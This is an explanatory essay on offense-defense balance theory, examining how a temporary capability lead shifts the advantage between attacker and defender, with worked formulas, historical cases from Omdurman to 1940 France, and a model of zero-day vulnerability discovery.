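# How a temporary capability lead changes the balance between attack and defence, and what happens as the capability spreads

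## What a capability lead is and how attack is compared with defence

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japanese cities in August. No other state could destroy a city with a single bomb until the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949.

A capability lead exists when one side can use a capability that its rival cannot yet use. The capability may be a weapon or a technique, such as a way into a rival's computers through a software flaw that nobody else has found. During the lead, the holder can attack without facing a reply in kind, and it can also strengthen its own defences. Meanwhile, the capability spreads (diffusion) as rivals copy, buy, steal or reinvent it, and somebody may build a defence against it. To judge whether the lead helps the attacker or the defender, and for how long, we need a way to compare attack with defence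 and a timeline of these events.

### The offense-defense balance

The standard way to compare attack with defence is the offense-defense balance, the relative ease of each. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, set out the classic version of the idea in 1978. He was writing about armies and territory, and said that offence has the advantage when a state finds it easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend its own. He divided this into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the other's blow.

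Twenty years later Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann, scholars in the same field, turned the money question into a ratio. They defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If the attacker must spend 3 for every 1 the defender has spent, the balance is 3:1, and a higher ratio means that attacking is harder. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) compares this definition with several others.

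A ratio below 1:1 would mean that attacking costs less than defending, which hardly ever happens on land. The defender shoots from behind cover while the attacker crosses open ground, and rivers, mountains and bad roads slow the advance. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, uses "offense dominant" for times when conquest is merely easier than usual. An old rule of thumb holds that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to break through. As Garfinkel and Dafoe give it, the rule concerns the concentration of force at a single point, so it is not a cost ratio of 3:1. The attacker picks that point while the defender has a whole border to hold, so an army no larger than the defender's may be able to mass three to one there.

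Even at a given date, the balance between attack and defence varies with the objective, the form of conflict and the actors, so Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance. For example, invading a neighbour has a different balance from breaking into the computers of its power stations. They also distinguish the balance for a concrete pair, such as England and France, from the balance for a typical pair in a system of states. A capability lead belongs to a concrete pair, and while it lasts, the cost ratio may depend heavily on which of the two is attacking.

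### Power, skill and the first move

Glaser and Kaufmann exclude three other factors from the ratio because each can decide a war without any change in how hard it is to attack.

Power here means the resources a state can draw on. A rich state that spends 12 on attacking a neighbour will win against a defence of 3 if the balance is 3:1, because it needs only 9. If the balance is 5:1, it needs 15 and loses, even though it is just as rich. Its win in the first case came from its wealth and isn't evidence that the weapons made attack easy.

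Military skill is how well a state uses its forces. A badly led defence can make attack look easy. Glaser and Kaufmann therefore estimate the balance as if both sides used their forces as well as they could, and count any difference in skill separately.

First-move advantage is what a side gains by striking before the other does. Jervis treated it as half of the balance between attack and defence. Glaser and Kaufmann treat it as a separate concept, and Garfinkel and Dafoe follow them. If two air forces are parked on open runways, for example, whichever strikes first may destroy most of the other, even if neither side has the resources to conquer the other's territory. The balance still affects how much a first strike is worth. In Van Evera's example, the force ratio between two states changes from 2:1 to 1:2. If attackers need a 3:1 advantage, this matters little, because neither state could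 conquer the other before or after the change. If they need only 1.5:1, the change reverses which state can conquer the other.

A small, poor state can hold a capability lead over a large, rich one. The lead changes how much attack or defence a given sum of money buys.

### From a ratio to a function

Garfinkel and Dafoe try to avoid two assumptions in expressing the balance between attack and defence as a single ratio. In an example they take from Sean Lynn-Jones, a state must invest $3 million to beat a defender that invests $1 million, so the balance is 3:1. The first assumption is that the ratio stays the same at every level of investment, so that $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million, which may not be true. The second is that an attack either succeeds completely or fails, but an attempt to disrupt a country's infrastructure by hacking can succeed in part, and with some probability.

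Their starting point is a contest success function, a tool that economists use to study competition and conflict:

E[S] = F(A, D)

In this formula, A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's, which might be measured in dollars or armoured divisions. S measures the attack's success, and might be the area captured, the economic value of that area, or 1 for a victory and 0 for a failure. The success an attacker can expect is a function, F, of both investments.

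A ratio of attacker to defender spending, such as 3:1, is incomplete unless it comes with the chance of success that the spending should buy. Suppose, for illustration, that the attacker's chance of winning is A / (A + 3D), where A is the attacker's spending and D is the defender's. If the defender spends 1, the attacker gets a one-in-four chance of winning by spending 1, a one-in-two chance by spending 3, and a three-in-four chance by spending 9.

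Van Evera had already proposed two measures that fit this scheme. The first is the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a target with comparable resources (one quarter in the made-up case). The second is the resource advantage the aggressor needs for a given chance of conquest. Garfinkel and Dafoe generalise both, but they invert the second by dividing the defender's spending by the attacker's, so a larger number means an easier attack.

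In the made-up function, doubling both budgets leaves every chance unchanged. Garfinkel and Dafoe's main result is that real contests may work differently. In their models of invasion and hacking, growing investment by both sides favours offence at first and then defence.

### The dates of a lead

Four dates matter in a capability lead. The leader's effective use begins when it has the capability and the people, organisation and equipment to apply it. The rival's first access comes when it gets the capability in some form, such as through a stolen design, a captured specimen or a successful test. The rival's effective use begins when it can also apply what it has. The remaining date is when the side under attack deploys a defence.

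Lead time is the period between when the leader can use a capability effectively and when a rival can. It does not end when the rival first gains access. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, but it still needed a stock of bombs and aircraft to carry them before it had a usable force, so the American lead continued after the test.

Suppose the leader can use a capability from month 0, while the rival first gets access in month 8 and can use it effectively from month 18. The lead time is 18 months. The defence may be ready before the lead ends, say in month 12, or well after it, say in month 30.

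| Period | Defence ready in month 12 | Defence ready in month 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Months 0–12 | Leader alone can attack; no defence | Leader alone can attack; no defence |
| Months 12–18 | Leader alone can attack, against a defence | Leader alone can attack; no defence |
| Months 18–30 | Both can attack, against a defence | Both can attack; no defence |
| After month 30 | Both can attack, against a defence | Both can attack, against a defence |

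The lead is 18 months in both columns, but the consequences are quite different. If the defence comes early, the rival gains the capability too late to do much harm with it. If the defence comes late, both sides spend a year able to attack but unable to protect themselves. A leader that looked only at the length of its lead would miss that year.

In practice, these dates are less clear, because defences go up piece by piece and the two sides may get theirs at different times. Some capabilities never meet a defence in the ordinary sense. Jervis thought defence against nuclear weapons was impossible, but that the threat of retaliation served the same purpose. Once each side could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, he argued, attack made no sense and security was about as easy to achieve as if the defence had the advantage. In such a case, the relevant date is when the rival's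 retaliatory force becomes able to survive an attack.

### What the theory predicts

Jervis's argument starts from the security dilemma: the steps a state takes to make itself safer tend to make its neighbours less safe. How far this escalates depends on the balance between attack and defence. At a balance of 3:1, one dollar of defence offsets three dollars of attacking force. If one state spends another $3 on its army, its neighbour can restore its own safety by spending $1. The neighbour could also use that added force to attack, so the first state spends a third of a dollar more, the neighbour a ninth, and so on. The total approaches $4.50 and the race dies out. If each dollar of attacking force instead takes two dollars of defence to offset, the neighbour answers the same $3 with $6, the first state answers with $12, and the race continues until the money runs out.

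This race also depends on the possibility that the neighbour's new forces are for attack. Jervis therefore added a second variable, whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can buy defensive forces without alarming its neighbours. The two variables give four combinations. The worst is when attack has the advantage and the forces look alike, and Jervis thought that Europe before 1914 came close to this. He thought that for most of history forces have looked alike but defence has had the advantage, which makes the security dilemma milder. Scholars disagree about how much a state can learn from its neighbour's weapons. In *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, Blagden contrasts defensive realists, who hope to infer a state's intentions from the forces it chooses, with offensive realists, who reply that an aggressor will hide its aims until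 it uses those forces to attack. He thinks that both camps misstate the effects of the balance between attack and defence.

Van Evera developed the theory furthest, listing ten ways in which easy conquest makes war more likely. Greedy states expect easy gains, and frightened ones seize territory because they cannot defend their existing borders. Striking first brings a greater advantage. Governments arm faster, hide more of their activities and reach fewer agreements, since a small violation by the other side could prove fatal. Small shifts in strength cause great alarm, which strengthens the case for preventive war (a war started now because the attacker expects to be relatively weaker later). Van Evera adds that believing conquest is easy creates the same dangers, even when the belief is wrong. In 1914 both sides expected a short war in which the first to move might gain an insurmountable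 advantage. Trenches and machine guns instead favoured the defence, and the armies suffered heavy losses for years.

Some theoretical work challenges the prediction that easy attack means more danger. James Fearon argued in 1995 that leaders should be more careful when conquest is easy, because a war then carries a greater risk of total defeat. Van Evera concedes that the logic seems sound but replies that there are very few historical examples of policymakers who reasoned that way. The shortage of examples is weaker evidence than it seems, because a war that caution prevented leaves less of a record than one that somebody argued for. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, extends a later model of Fearon's and finds that as the advantage of offence grows, states do worse at first and then better. On this evidence, the prediction is a reasonable first guess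 but not a general rule.

### Whether anyone can measure the balance

After the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, early analyses suggested that cheap missiles had given the advantage back to the defence. An anti-tank missile cost about $20,000 and a tank about $500,000, which seemed to support this view. Closer study of the war cast doubt on it, and five years later Jervis could still give no firm judgement. This gives reason to doubt that specialists can settle the question before a war, since they could not settle it afterwards even with the prices known.

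This is the most damaging of the criticisms that Lynn-Jones (2001) collects in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*. Some critics object that most weapons serve for both attack and defence. Others object to particular definitions. Van Evera's definition of the balance includes technology, doctrine, geography, domestic politics and alliances, and so many parts make it hard to measure. It also threatens to make the theory circular: if the balance is defined as the feasibility of conquest, the claim that easy conquest leads to war has little left to explain. Critics also challenged Glaser and Kaufmann's narrower ratio. *Taking Offense at Offense Defense Theory* (Davis, Finel and colleagues), an exchange of letters in the journal that had published both 1998 articles, contains criticisms of both definitions and replies from Van Evera, Glaser and Kaufmann. Lynn-Jones reports the criticism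 that Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio ignores how each side's choices in war affect the other's, and that it still mixes the balance with power and skill.

Glaser and Kaufmann answer doubts about measuring the balance by arguing that military planners already do most of the necessary analysis. To judge whether an army could take certain ground, planners compare the forces, the terrain and the likely plans, and work through how the campaign would unfold. Anyone who can do this can also vary the attacker's budget in the analysis until the attack succeeds, then divide that budget by the defender's. A rough figure is enough, because the theory only requires distinguishing a ratio of 3:1 from one of 1:1.

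This answer is persuasive for familiar weapons and a named pair of opponents. It also fits Lynn-Jones's proposal to study several balances, at the level of the world, a region or a pair of states, instead of looking for a single one. The answer is less persuasive when one side has only just acquired a capability, the rival has never used it and no defence against it exists. The military staffs of 1914 planned their campaigns in great detail but still misjudged what machine guns and trenches would do to an attack. Early in a lead, an estimate of which way the balance has moved is more reliable than any figure for how far it has moved.

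## When one side has the capability and when both do

A better weapon strengthens whoever holds it, in attack and in defence. If only one of two neighbouring armies has long-range artillery, it can shell the other's fortresses from a safe distance and the other's troops as they advance. This is the asymmetric case. When the neighbour gets artillery of its own, the two sets of guns partly cancel out. The technology's tilt, meaning whether it helps attack or defence more once both sides have it, becomes visible only in this symmetric case.

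Confusing the two cases leads to bad predictions. A weapon that will favour defence once every army has it may make its inventor's neighbours easier to conquer while only the inventor has it. Someone who considers only the later case might underestimate the danger to those neighbours during the lead.

### A worked example

Suppose that an attack's chance of success is

aA / (aA + dD)

As before, A is what the attacker spends and D is what the defender spends. The multipliers a and d measure how much each unit of spending achieves in attack and in defence. If both sides spend 1, with a = 1 and d = 3, the attack succeeds 25% of the time. These numbers are illustrative.

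Now suppose a new technology doubles the effect of attacking forces and quadruples the effect of defending forces, so it tilts towards defence. If only the attacker has it, a rises to 2 and d stays at 3, which gives 2 / (2 + 3), or 40%. If only the defender has it, a stays at 1 and d rises to 12, which gives 1 / (1 + 12), or 7.7%. If both have it, the result is 2 / (2 + 12), or 14.3%.

The table compares this with a technology that favours attack because it quadruples the effect of attacking forces but only doubles that of defending forces. The ratio after each percentage is how much the attacker would have to spend, relative to the defender, to have an even chance of success.

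| Who has the technology | Attack ×2, defence ×4 | Attack ×4, defence ×2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 25% (3:1) | 25% (3:1) |
| Attacker only | 40% (1.5:1) | 57.1% (0.75:1) |
| Defender only | 7.7% (12:1) | 14.3% (6:1) |
| Both sides | 14.3% (6:1) | 40% (1.5:1) |

A technology that favours defence when both sides have it can therefore still help a state conquer its neighbour. While only the attacker has it, the attacker-to-defender ratio needed for an even chance of success falls by half, from 3:1 to 1.5:1. When the defender gets it too, the ratio rises to 6:1, twice what it was before either side had the technology.

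The pattern is easier to see in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At equal spending, the odds of a successful attack are a/d, which is 1 to 3 at the start. A technology that multiplies attack by m and defence by n changes these odds by a factor of m if only the attacker has it, 1/n if only the defender has it, and m/n if both do. When both sides have it, it favours attack if m is larger than n and defence if n is larger. Whichever it favours, a side that has the technology alone gains in attack whenever m is above 1 and in defence whenever n is above 1.

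In an example with two equally rich states, either state's attack on the other initially has a 25% chance of success. If one state alone gains a technology that improves defence more than attack, its attacks succeed 40% of the time and its rival's only 7.7%. Once the rival catches up, both figures are 14.3%. The former leader is then much less able to attack successfully, but it is still safer than it was at the start. If the technology instead improves attack more than defence, the leader's attacks succeed 57.1% of the time during the lead and the rival's 14.3%. Once both have it, each state's attacks succeed 40% of the time, so the state that introduced the technology is less safe than if the technology had never existed.

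The tilt also affects whether the leader keeps land it takes during its lead. Suppose it seizes a province, and the rival then gets the same technology and can still match the leader's spending. If the technology tilts towards defence, the rival has a 14.3% chance of retaking the province, down from 25% before the technology existed, so a short lead can bring a lasting conquest. If the technology tilts towards attack, the rival's chance is 40%.

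One of the standard objections to offense-defense theory that Lynn-Jones lists is that the balance explains little because it always favours the defence. In the defence-tilted column of the table, the defender is more likely to win in every row, but the attacker's chance of winning still ranges from 7.7% to 40%. A government that would never gamble on a 7.7% chance might gamble on a 40% chance.

Even a technology with no direct use in attack can help an attacker, because it frees forces from guarding the border. Suppose the two states each have a budget of 2 and spend half on defence and half on attack. One of them then finds a way to make its defences four times as effective, without improving its attacking forces. It can now hold its border as well as before for 0.25 and spend 1.75 on attack. Against a rival that still spends 1 on defence, its chance of success rises from 25% to about 37%.

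The formula leaves out the effect of rising investment on both sides, and it assumes that a side either has the capability or doesn't. An army with a few captured guns and no ammunition would fall between the rows of the table.

### The machine gun in Sudan and in France

The machine gun lets us compare the two cases, because European armies first used it against people who had none and later against each other. Hiram Maxim built the first fully automatic version in 1884, and it could fire about 600 rounds a minute.

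On 2 September 1898, General Herbert Kitchener's army of about 26,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers stood outside Omdurman, the capital of the Mahdist state in Sudan. The army had modern rifles, 80 artillery pieces and 44 Maxim guns, some on land and some on gunboats in the Nile. The Mahdist ruler, the Khalifa Abdallahi, had about 50,000 men with spears, swords and mostly older rifles. They attacked across open ground in daylight. By the usual estimates, more than 10,000 of them died, while Kitchener's army had fewer than 50 killed and about 400 wounded. His army took the city the same day, and Britain and Egypt ruled Sudan until 1956.

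Kitchener was the invader, but for most of the morning his men stood in line and shot at people running towards them. Van Evera distinguishes strategic offence, which is taking and holding territory, from tactical offence, which is an attack that need not take ground. Kitchener combined strategic offence with tactical defence. He had marched within range of the enemy's capital and begun to shell it, so the Khalifa had to attack, abandon the city or wait for a siege. An invader who can force that choice can conquer a country with a weapon that works best from a fixed position.

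During the battle, the British also made an attack without massed firepower. About 400 cavalrymen of the 21st Lancers charged what looked like a small body of men and rode into a much larger one hidden in a dry watercourse. Twenty-one of the cavalrymen were killed in a few minutes, nearly half of the army's dead for the day.

The Maxims did not win the battle alone. The artillery opened fire first, at a range where the Khalifa's men could not fire back, and riflemen did much of the killing. Kitchener had built a railway across the desert to bring up his supplies. The Khalifa also chose badly, since the machine guns would have been far less useful against a night attack or in the streets of Omdurman. The battle is therefore evidence about modern weapons, of which the Maxim is the best known, and the organisation behind them.

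Fifteen months later, the British army fought an opponent that also had modern weapons, at Colenso in South Africa in December 1899. Boer riflemen held trenches above a river with magazine-fed German rifles and a few modern artillery pieces. The British attacked with several times as many men and lost more than 1,100, including prisoners, while the Boers lost about 40. The comparison with Omdurman is imperfect because training, terrain and generalship all differed. Still, an army that had won easily against older weapons failed badly once its opponent could return accurate fire from cover. Britain eventually won the war by sending more than 400,000 troops. In Glaser and Kaufmann's sense that was a victory of power, and it is weak evidence of how easy it was to attack.

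On the Western Front, both sides had machine guns from the start. In 1914 the British and German armies each had about two per battalion, and both used guns descended from Maxim's design. On 1 July 1916, after a week of bombardment, the British attacked on the Somme. German machine-gunners came up from deep dugouts and fired on the infantry as it crossed open ground. The British had 57,470 casualties that day, including 19,240 dead. By November the British and French had advanced about 10 kilometres at the deepest point, and each side had lost more than 400,000 men. Many of the German losses came in counterattacks to recover lost trenches.

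The men who attacked on the Somme had Maxim guns supporting them, as Kitchener had, but they also had to walk towards the enemy's machine guns. The guns helped the defenders more than the attackers. A heavy machine gun with its mount, water and ammunition needed a crew of several men, who could hardly carry it forward under fire. The defender's gun was already in place, with its crew under cover and its field of fire cleared. In the formula, the machine gun multiplied defence by much more than it multiplied attack.

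Artillery caused more casualties on the Western Front than machine guns did, and trenches and barbed wire held attackers in the line of fire, so no single weapon explains the stalemate. The two settings still support the distinction, because the same family of guns aided a quick conquest when one side had it and contributed to a deadlock when both did.

Evidence of this kind needs care because, as Blagden notes, wars happen only when at least one side thinks the conditions are good enough to gamble on violence. A list of colonial wars will therefore contain many cases in which the invader's lead was large and few in which it was too small to tempt anyone. Such cases can show that a lead can make conquest easy, but not how often it does.

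### Does a lead belong to the balance or to power?

Definitions of the offense-defense balance differ on how to classify a weapon that only one side has. It could count as a change in the balance or as part of the stronger state's power.

Glaser and Kaufmann's cost ratio compares what each side must spend to achieve a given result, and leaves out the resources each side has. A better weapon reduces the spending its holder needs without adding to its resources, so by their definition a lead is part of the balance. A pair of states therefore has two balances, one for each direction of attack. In the defence-tilted example, they are 1.5:1 when the leader attacks and 12:1 when the rival attacks.

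Van Evera's definition similarly includes a superior weapon in the balance between attack and defence, unless the weapon itself is counted as a resource. This is because the definition compares states with similar resources and counts technology as part of the balance.

A narrower definition leads to the opposite conclusion. Drawing on a 2005 book by the political scientist Keir Lieber, Blagden describes a "core" version of the theory whose supporters define the balance by technology alone. They argue that technology is the only part of the balance shared across the whole system of states, since factors such as geography differ from case to case. But a weapon that only one state has is not shared across the system either, so a consistent supporter of the core version would have to count a lead as power rather than as part of the balance.

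In *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984), Jack Levy, another political scientist, examined attempts to classify eight centuries of warfare by whether attack or defence had the advantage. He concluded that the concept of a balance between the two was too vague and broad to be useful, although its separate components might be. Capability leads make such a classification even harder. Omdurman and the Somme were only 18 years apart, and a single label for the period would have to describe both. A statistical test that gives each period one balance would have the same problem.

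The military analyst Stephen Biddle avoids the difficulty by keeping the two ideas apart. According to the Dupuy Institute, an American organisation that studies the history of combat, he divides technological explanations into two schools. The first concerns tilt, or whether the weapons of the day favour attackers or defenders. The second, which he calls dyadic technology theory, concerns a lead, or which of two states has the better weapons, regardless of which is attacking.

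The choice between these definitions cannot change the outcome of a war. In the defence-tilted example, the leader's chances are the same as if it had no new technology but twice the attacking budget and four times the defensive budget. Someone who saw only the results of the fighting could not tell whether a state had won through better weapons or more money, which may help explain the complaint that Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio mixes the balance with power.

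A rival can copy a weapon, but it cannot copy its opponent's wealth in the same way. When it copies the weapon, the chances change in both directions, by amounts that depend on the tilt. To work out how a lead will end, it therefore helps to keep three quantities separate: the money on each side, the technology on each side, and the tilt. Blagden similarly treats a state's resources and the available technology, in its geographical setting, as separate inputs to the state's ability to carry out a particular mission.

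Blagden also treats the balance as a factor in each state's own decision about whether an attack would achieve its aims with acceptable losses. Much of the theory instead treats it as a fact about the relationship between two states, which might show whether they can trust each other. Blagden's approach suits the asymmetric case well, because the two sides will reach different answers. It also keeps the motive for war separate from the means. A better gun does not give a state a reason to attack, but it may make an attack worthwhile for a state that already wants its neighbour's land.

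### Whether weapons decide the outcome

Theorists of the balance between attack and defence have usually expected inventions that improve mobility to favour attack and those that improve firepower to favour defence. As Blagden explains their reasoning, an attacker has to move to fight abroad, while a defender needs firepower to drive it off. The rule did not hold at Omdurman, where only one side had the firepower.

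Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, tested the conventional view on four developments since 1850: railways, the revolution in artillery and small arms, the tank, and nuclear weapons. He accepts that technology can occasionally favour one side, but concludes that perceptions of a technological balance have little effect on the likelihood of war. Van Evera holds almost the opposite view, that the perceived balance has even larger effects than the real one. Their dispute is about how governments act on their beliefs, and it doesn't settle how much a lead helps once fighting starts.

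Sceptics who doubt that weapons alone determine the balance between attack and defence find some of their best evidence in the history of the tank. In May 1940 France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, and some French models had thicker armour and better guns. Judged by weapons alone, both sides had the capability and the defenders had a slight advantage. But Germany concentrated its tanks in armoured divisions with radios and close air support, while France spread many of its own among the infantry, and Germany defeated France in six weeks.

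Biddle built a general theory on differences of this kind. In *Military Power* (2004), he argues that force employment, the doctrine by which an army uses its forces in battle, matters as much as the number of troops or the quality of their weapons. His examples include the German offensive of March 1918. The Germans had few tanks, and both sides had similar guns. After a short, very heavy bombardment, small groups of German infantry moved forward from cover to cover and went around strongpoints. They advanced about 60 kilometres in two weeks, partly over ground where the British had taken months to gain 10 kilometres.

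This is strong evidence that an attack could succeed against machine guns. It is weaker evidence about how much tactics contributed, because the Germans also had more men at the point of attack after their war with Russia ended, and thick fog hid their first advance. The offensive then ran out of supplies and fresh troops and did not win the war.

Biddle also objects to how theorists measure the balance. A cost ratio such as 3:1 is hard to observe, and *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory* (Biddle, 2001) discusses quantities that one can count. According to Blagden, these include the attacker's casualties per defender casualty and per unit of territory taken. Such figures need care when one side has a lead. At Omdurman, the men who charged lost over 200 dead for every one of Kitchener's. That ratio alone makes attack look hopeless, but Kitchener's army was the invader, and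 the battle gave it control of the country. Territory gained per casualty would better reflect the value of its lead.

Lynn-Jones reports that Biddle, Lieber and James Fearon tested whether the balance between attack and defence could explain who wins battles or how often wars occur, and concluded that it could not. At a conference at Harvard in 2000, the political scientist Dan Reiter said it was time to give up on offence-defence theory. Coletta, in a review of Lieber's later book, still hopes that a more practical version might be useful for deterrence policy, but thinks it would have to meet Lieber's challenge to say when, if ever, technology can be designed to preserve peace.

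Defenders of the concept have several replies. Glaser and Kaufmann assume skilled armies, which excludes bad leadership but still includes the tactics a good army would choose, and Van Evera already includes doctrine in the balance. Blagden refers to "physical and human technologies", so a method of organising troops can count as well as a gun. He adds that the offensive realists who dismiss the balance rely on it in their own theories, for example when they argue that wide seas make conquest difficult, or that an army can win quickly when conditions suit an armoured breakthrough. Both are claims about the relative ease of attack and defence.

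These replies keep the concept but drop the idea that weapons alone determine it. That seems right, and the worked example can include tactics too. Suppose that both sides have the defence-tilted technology, so that an attack succeeds 14.3% of the time. If one army then finds tactics that make its attacks three times as effective, its chance of success rises to 6 / (6 + 12), or 33.3%. If the defender then doubles the effectiveness of its defence by holding its front line lightly and keeping reserves further back, the chance falls to 6 / (6 + 24), or 20%. New tactics thus have the same kind of effect as a new weapon, and one side can lead in tactics even when both have the same weapons.

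The defenders have more trouble with prediction, because people can count an opponent's guns before a war but find it much harder to see how well its officers will use them. The French and German staffs knew roughly how many tanks the other side had in 1940, but they could predict little from those numbers. An observer who counts only the rival's equipment during a capability lead will therefore expect the leader's advantage to end sooner than it does.

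## How the balance shifts as both sides acquire more of the capability

A state that can afford to wall off only half its border gains little from the wall, because an attacker can march around the end. If the state spends twice as much and closes the whole border, the wall becomes far more than twice as useful. Garfinkel and Dafoe use this example to show that the amount each side invests can change the balance between attack and defence, even when neither side has better technology. They suggest that France in 1940 was such a case. The Maginot Line, its chain of eastern fortifications, did not extend along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany planned its attack to exploit the gap. France might have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

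After a capability lead ends, both sides usually keep acquiring more of the capability. The earlier formulas depend only on the ratio between the two investments, so they cannot show the effect of this continued growth.

Garfinkel and Dafoe track the change with two measures they generalised from Van Evera's. The ratio-for-success is the defender's investment divided by the smallest attacking investment that achieves a given result. Success-from-a-ratio is the success an attacker can expect at a fixed ratio of investments, such as equal spending. They use the term OD-scaling (offensive-then-defensive) for cases where both measures rise as the two sides increase their investments from a low level, then fall once investments are high, meaning that attack becomes easier and then harder.

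### Two armies on a border

In their model of an invasion, the attacker can strike at any of N points along a border. Only a limited force, M, can fight at one point before the troops get in each other's way. To break through, the attacker needs more than B times the defender's strength at that point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so its best choice is to spread its army evenly, with D/N at each point. The attacker does best by filling as many points as it can up to the limit. At each point it fills, the force that gets through is

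M − B × D/N

or zero if this is negative. The table uses the values from their own illustration: 10 points, a required ratio of 2:1, and a limit of 1 unit of force per point.

| Defender's army | Force that gets through if the attacker's army is equal | Attacking army needed to get 1 unit through | Ratio-for-success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.07 |
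| 4 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0 | No army is large enough | 0 |

When each army has 1 unit, the attacker sends everything to one point, where it meets a defence of 0.1, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. With 2 units each, the attacker can do this at two points, and more gets through in total even though the defence at each point has doubled. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this gap exploitation. Once the defender has 5 units, every point holds 0.5, which is enough to stop the largest force that can fight there. At this stage, called defensive saturation, even an attacker with a hundred units would get nothing through.

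The rise at low levels depends on measuring success by the size of the force that gets through. As a share of the attacking army, that force falls at every step, from 80% to 60%, 40% and 20%. Garfinkel and Dafoe justify their measure by arguing that a larger force inside the country can take more land and attack the remaining defenders from behind. That is reasonable for a war of conquest, but an attacker that cares mainly about its losses would see each step as favouring defence.

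The idea that a front needs a minimum density of troops goes back at least to 1960, when the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart argued for it. In 1991, Stephen Biddle and colleagues published a far more detailed model, with several dozen parameters, that also produces OD-scaling. Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the idea to the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies used deception to make Germany spread its army over many possible landing sites, then concentrated on five beaches, one of which became congested. Germany could have defended every plausible site if both sides had had much larger armies, while much smaller armies might have left the Allies unable to land enough men to achieve anything.

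### One hundred software flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe's other model concerns zero-day vulnerabilities, software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. In 2010 researchers discovered Stuxnet, an American and Israeli program that had attacked an Iranian nuclear facility and used four such flaws in Windows. In the model, the attacker is anyone looking for zero-days in a system, and the defender is everyone who wants to find and fix them. The software has N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. The number of flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has missed is

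E[S] = A × (N − D) / N

as long as neither A nor D is larger than N. Suppose there are 100 flaws and each side finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other. The attacker then finds 100p flaws, the defender misses a share 1 − p of them, and the attacker is left with 100p(1 − p).

At p = 0.1 the attacker finds 10 flaws and the defender has found 1 of them, which leaves 9 usable. At p = 0.5 the attacker finds 50 and the defender has found half of those, which leaves 25. At p = 0.9 the attacker finds 90, but the defender has found 81 of them, which leaves 9 again. The causes are the same as in the invasion. When both sides search poorly, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can exploit most of those it finds. As both improve, their finds overlap more, until few flaws are known to only one side.

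These figures apply when both sides improve together. If one side reaches 0.9 while the other is still at 0.1, the outcome is quite different while the lead lasts.

| How the two sides get from 0.1 to 0.9 | Usable flaws at the start | On the way | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together | 9 | 25 | 9 |
| Defender first | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Attacker first | 9 | 81 | 9 |

All three routes start and end at 9, so the lead affects only what happens in between. But most of the harm may happen then. If the attacker leads for six months and has 81 usable flaws throughout, it gets as many flaw-months as it would in four and a half years with 9. It can also do harm in those months that later fixes won't undo, such as stealing data.

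A small lead helps too. If the defender's probability of finding a flaw always stays 0.2 above the attacker's, the number of usable flaws never exceeds 16. If it stays 0.2 below, the number reaches 36. This is the basic argument for defender-first access, or giving selected defenders a capability before it becomes widely available. When the attacker then catches up, the number rises from 1 to 9, which will feel like a defeat to defenders even though they are no worse off than at the start.

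### The same flaws, late fixes and new code

The example relies on three assumptions that are not quite true: the two sides search independently, finding a flaw is the same as fixing it, and nobody writes new code.

If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. In the extreme case at p = 0.5, both find the same 50 flaws and the attacker has none left. Garfinkel and Dafoe think highly optimised automated tools may overlap more than human searchers do, so automation might help attackers less at first than the simple model suggests. But overlap helps the defender little when the attacker has a large lead. If the attacker finds 90 flaws and the defender finds only 10 of those, the attacker still has 80.

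The evidence on how often human searchers find the same flaws is discouraging for defenders. Eric Rescorla, a computer security researcher, argued in 2005 that defensive searching achieves little because an attacker is unlikely to have found the same flaws as the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that a 2017 RAND Corporation study, the most sophisticated they knew of, supports his argument but doesn't settle the matter. In their model, Rescorla is right at low levels of effort. At p = 0.1, the defender removes only 1 of the 10 flaws the attacker has found. When searchers are much stronger, the defender removes most of the attacker's flaws, so Rescorla's conclusion would no longer hold.

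Late fixes do more to weaken the optimistic half of the pattern, in which the attacker's usable flaws fall at high levels of p. If defenders have installed fixes for only half the flaws they have found, the attacker has 9.5 usable flaws at p = 0.1, 37.5 at p = 0.5 and 49.5 at p = 0.9. The number keeps rising, so better searching on both sides helps the attacker throughout. Late fixes also weaken a defender's lead, because a published fix can show an attacker where the flaw was. If the defender has found 90 flaws and the attacker only 10, the simple model leaves 1 usable flaw. If all the fixes are public but only half are installed, the attacker can use the 45 flaws that remain open as well as the 1 it found alone, or 46 in total. A defender in this position gains more from installing fixes faster than from searching better.

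New code moves both sides back towards the middle. If the amount of software doubles, bringing the number of flaws to 200, and each side still puts in 90 units of effort, the attacker has 49.5 usable flaws instead of 9. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect a decisive advantage for defence only if defenders can find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers add new ones. It also matters who searches each update first. If an update adds 50 flaws and attackers search it first, with p = 0.9, they gain 45 until the defender catches up. If the developer searches equally well before release, only 5 remain. Developers can always search first because they have the code before anyone else, but they have to do it before release.

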